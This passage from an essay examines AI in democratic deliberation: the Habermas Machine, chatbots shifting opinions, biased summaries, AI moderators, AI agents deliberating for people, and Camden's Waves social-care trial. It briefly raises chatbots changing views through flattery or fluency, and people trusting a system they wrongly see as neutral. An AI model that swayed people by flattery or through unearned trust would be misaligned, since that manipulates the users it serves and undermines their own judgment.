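Joshua Cohen, whose theory of deliberation appears earlier, raised a related worry about the Habermas Machine in a 2025 letter to *Science* with Henrik Kugelberg. According to a summary by the research lab MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they think it is objective and don't understand its design choices. If so, some people may have moved toward the group statement because they thought a neutral machine had worked out the right answer.

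Talking to a chatbot can change people's opinions even without a group. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with one of six language models, sending two to ten messages each. The proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the models' influence with the effect of deliberating with other people. They found that the models influenced opinions substantially.

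This comparison could also help explain the results of deliberative polls. Someone who talks only to a chatbot can't become loyal to other participants. If chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll and by about as much, arguments and information would be a more likely cause of the poll's results than loyalty. But chatbots could produce the same average change for a different reason, such as flattery or fluency.

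Summaries can distort a discussion too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions and varied with the order of the opinions. The revised statements in the 2024 study over-represented minority positions instead, so a council that asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a consultation shouldn't expect the Habermas Machine's results. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports AI facilitation, warns about false consensus and recommends judging systems by the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction.

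### AI moderators

An AI system can also moderate while people talk directly to one another, with mixed effects on their decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Each member knew facts that others lacked, so the group had to pool them to find the best city. OpenAI's GPT-4o got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more information. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision.

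*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on a task in which groups had to select the right candidate. Under each of two kinds of AI facilitation, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%).

Everyone in these experiments was looking for the same correct answer, so better decisions don't show that people became less selfish. But in the Hamburg game, informed players could gain by lying about what they knew. A moderator who encourages people to share information may achieve much less when they have a reason to hide it.

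AI moderators may be more useful against one-sided arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials in which a bot called Alex joined ten-minute discussions of AI in healthcare and added arguments that the group hadn't considered. The range of arguments widened even when participants knew that Alex was an AI. If group polarization comes partly from a skewed pool of arguments, widening the pool should help to limit it.

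In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people for divisive political conversations and gave one person in each pair an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

### Letting AI agents deliberate for people

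With an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Having an AI agent deliberate for a person removes most of the ways in which deliberation is supposed to make people less self-interested. The person doesn't have to justify anything to anyone, or listen to a neighbour whose house has flooded. The agent may propose something generous, but the person it represents could read the result and still want what she wanted before.

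Agents may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each member's initial answer to an AI agent. The agents then held their own discussions. In the two comparisons designed to treat people and agents most alike, the share of groups that reached full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher among the agents. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. Reaching consensus didn't make the agents' groups more accurate. A logic puzzle has a right answer and involves no conflict of interests, so the study doesn't show how agents would handle one, but it is a good reason not to use agreement among agents to predict agreement among people.

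### The Camden trial

The Waves trial in Camden used AI tools with residents who had a real stake in the subject, since most people will need social care at some point. It ended in March 2026. After the panel of 41 had met, more than 550 residents commented on the emerging ideas, and 30 of the panel returned for three more sessions. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes how the technology performed:

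| Tool | Purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remesh | Collect residents' answers and predict which ones others would agree with | The council used the answers but not the predictions, because of unresolved technical questions |
| PSi | Run audio discussions and votes with few facilitators | Staff still had to help, and participants found it harder to use than Zoom |
| KnowMore | Answer questions from a fixed set of trusted sources | Hardly anyone used it |

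Demos had found that groups without a facilitator got better with practice, but quieter members often stayed silent. For the last phase, the council dropped PSi and KnowMore, and held the discussions on Zoom. The final results are therefore mostly evidence about discussion run by people. In *We Care* (2026), a paper for Camden Council's cabinet, officials still preferred in-person or hybrid formats to fully digital ones.

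The panel agreed on what it expected from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government. Support ranged from 83% to 97%, above the 73% threshold members had set for consensus. The council's impact report, also called *We Care* (2026), cautions that some groups ran out of time and left tensions unresolved.

Many of the expectations would benefit others, such as better pay for care workers and more support for unpaid carers. Some could also protect the residents themselves. The panel wanted the government to raise the thresholds at which people must pay for their own care, in line with inflation, and some members had said they feared losing their savings or their home. Of the 1,200 people who answered the first question, 64% had never drawn on care. They didn't know how much care they would need, a little like people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, so even a selfish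 person might want a generous system as insurance.

The project aimed partly to find out what people were willing to contribute. The panel expected individuals to look out for neighbours, volunteer in ways that were realistic for them and plan for their own old age. It also supported "fair contributions" to the cost of care, but its expectations don't include an amount for residents to pay, so we can't tell how much they would give up for people who need more care than they do.

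In the final phase, 83% of the panel, about 25 people, said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. They were judging the change from memory, and their answers don't show whether they had become more willing to help or only understood the system better. The 11 people who didn't return for the last phase might have answered differently. One participant later contacted the national association of social services directors to campaign for free public transport for London's care workers. That was effort on other people's behalf, unless the participant was a care worker, and the council doesn't say whether they were.
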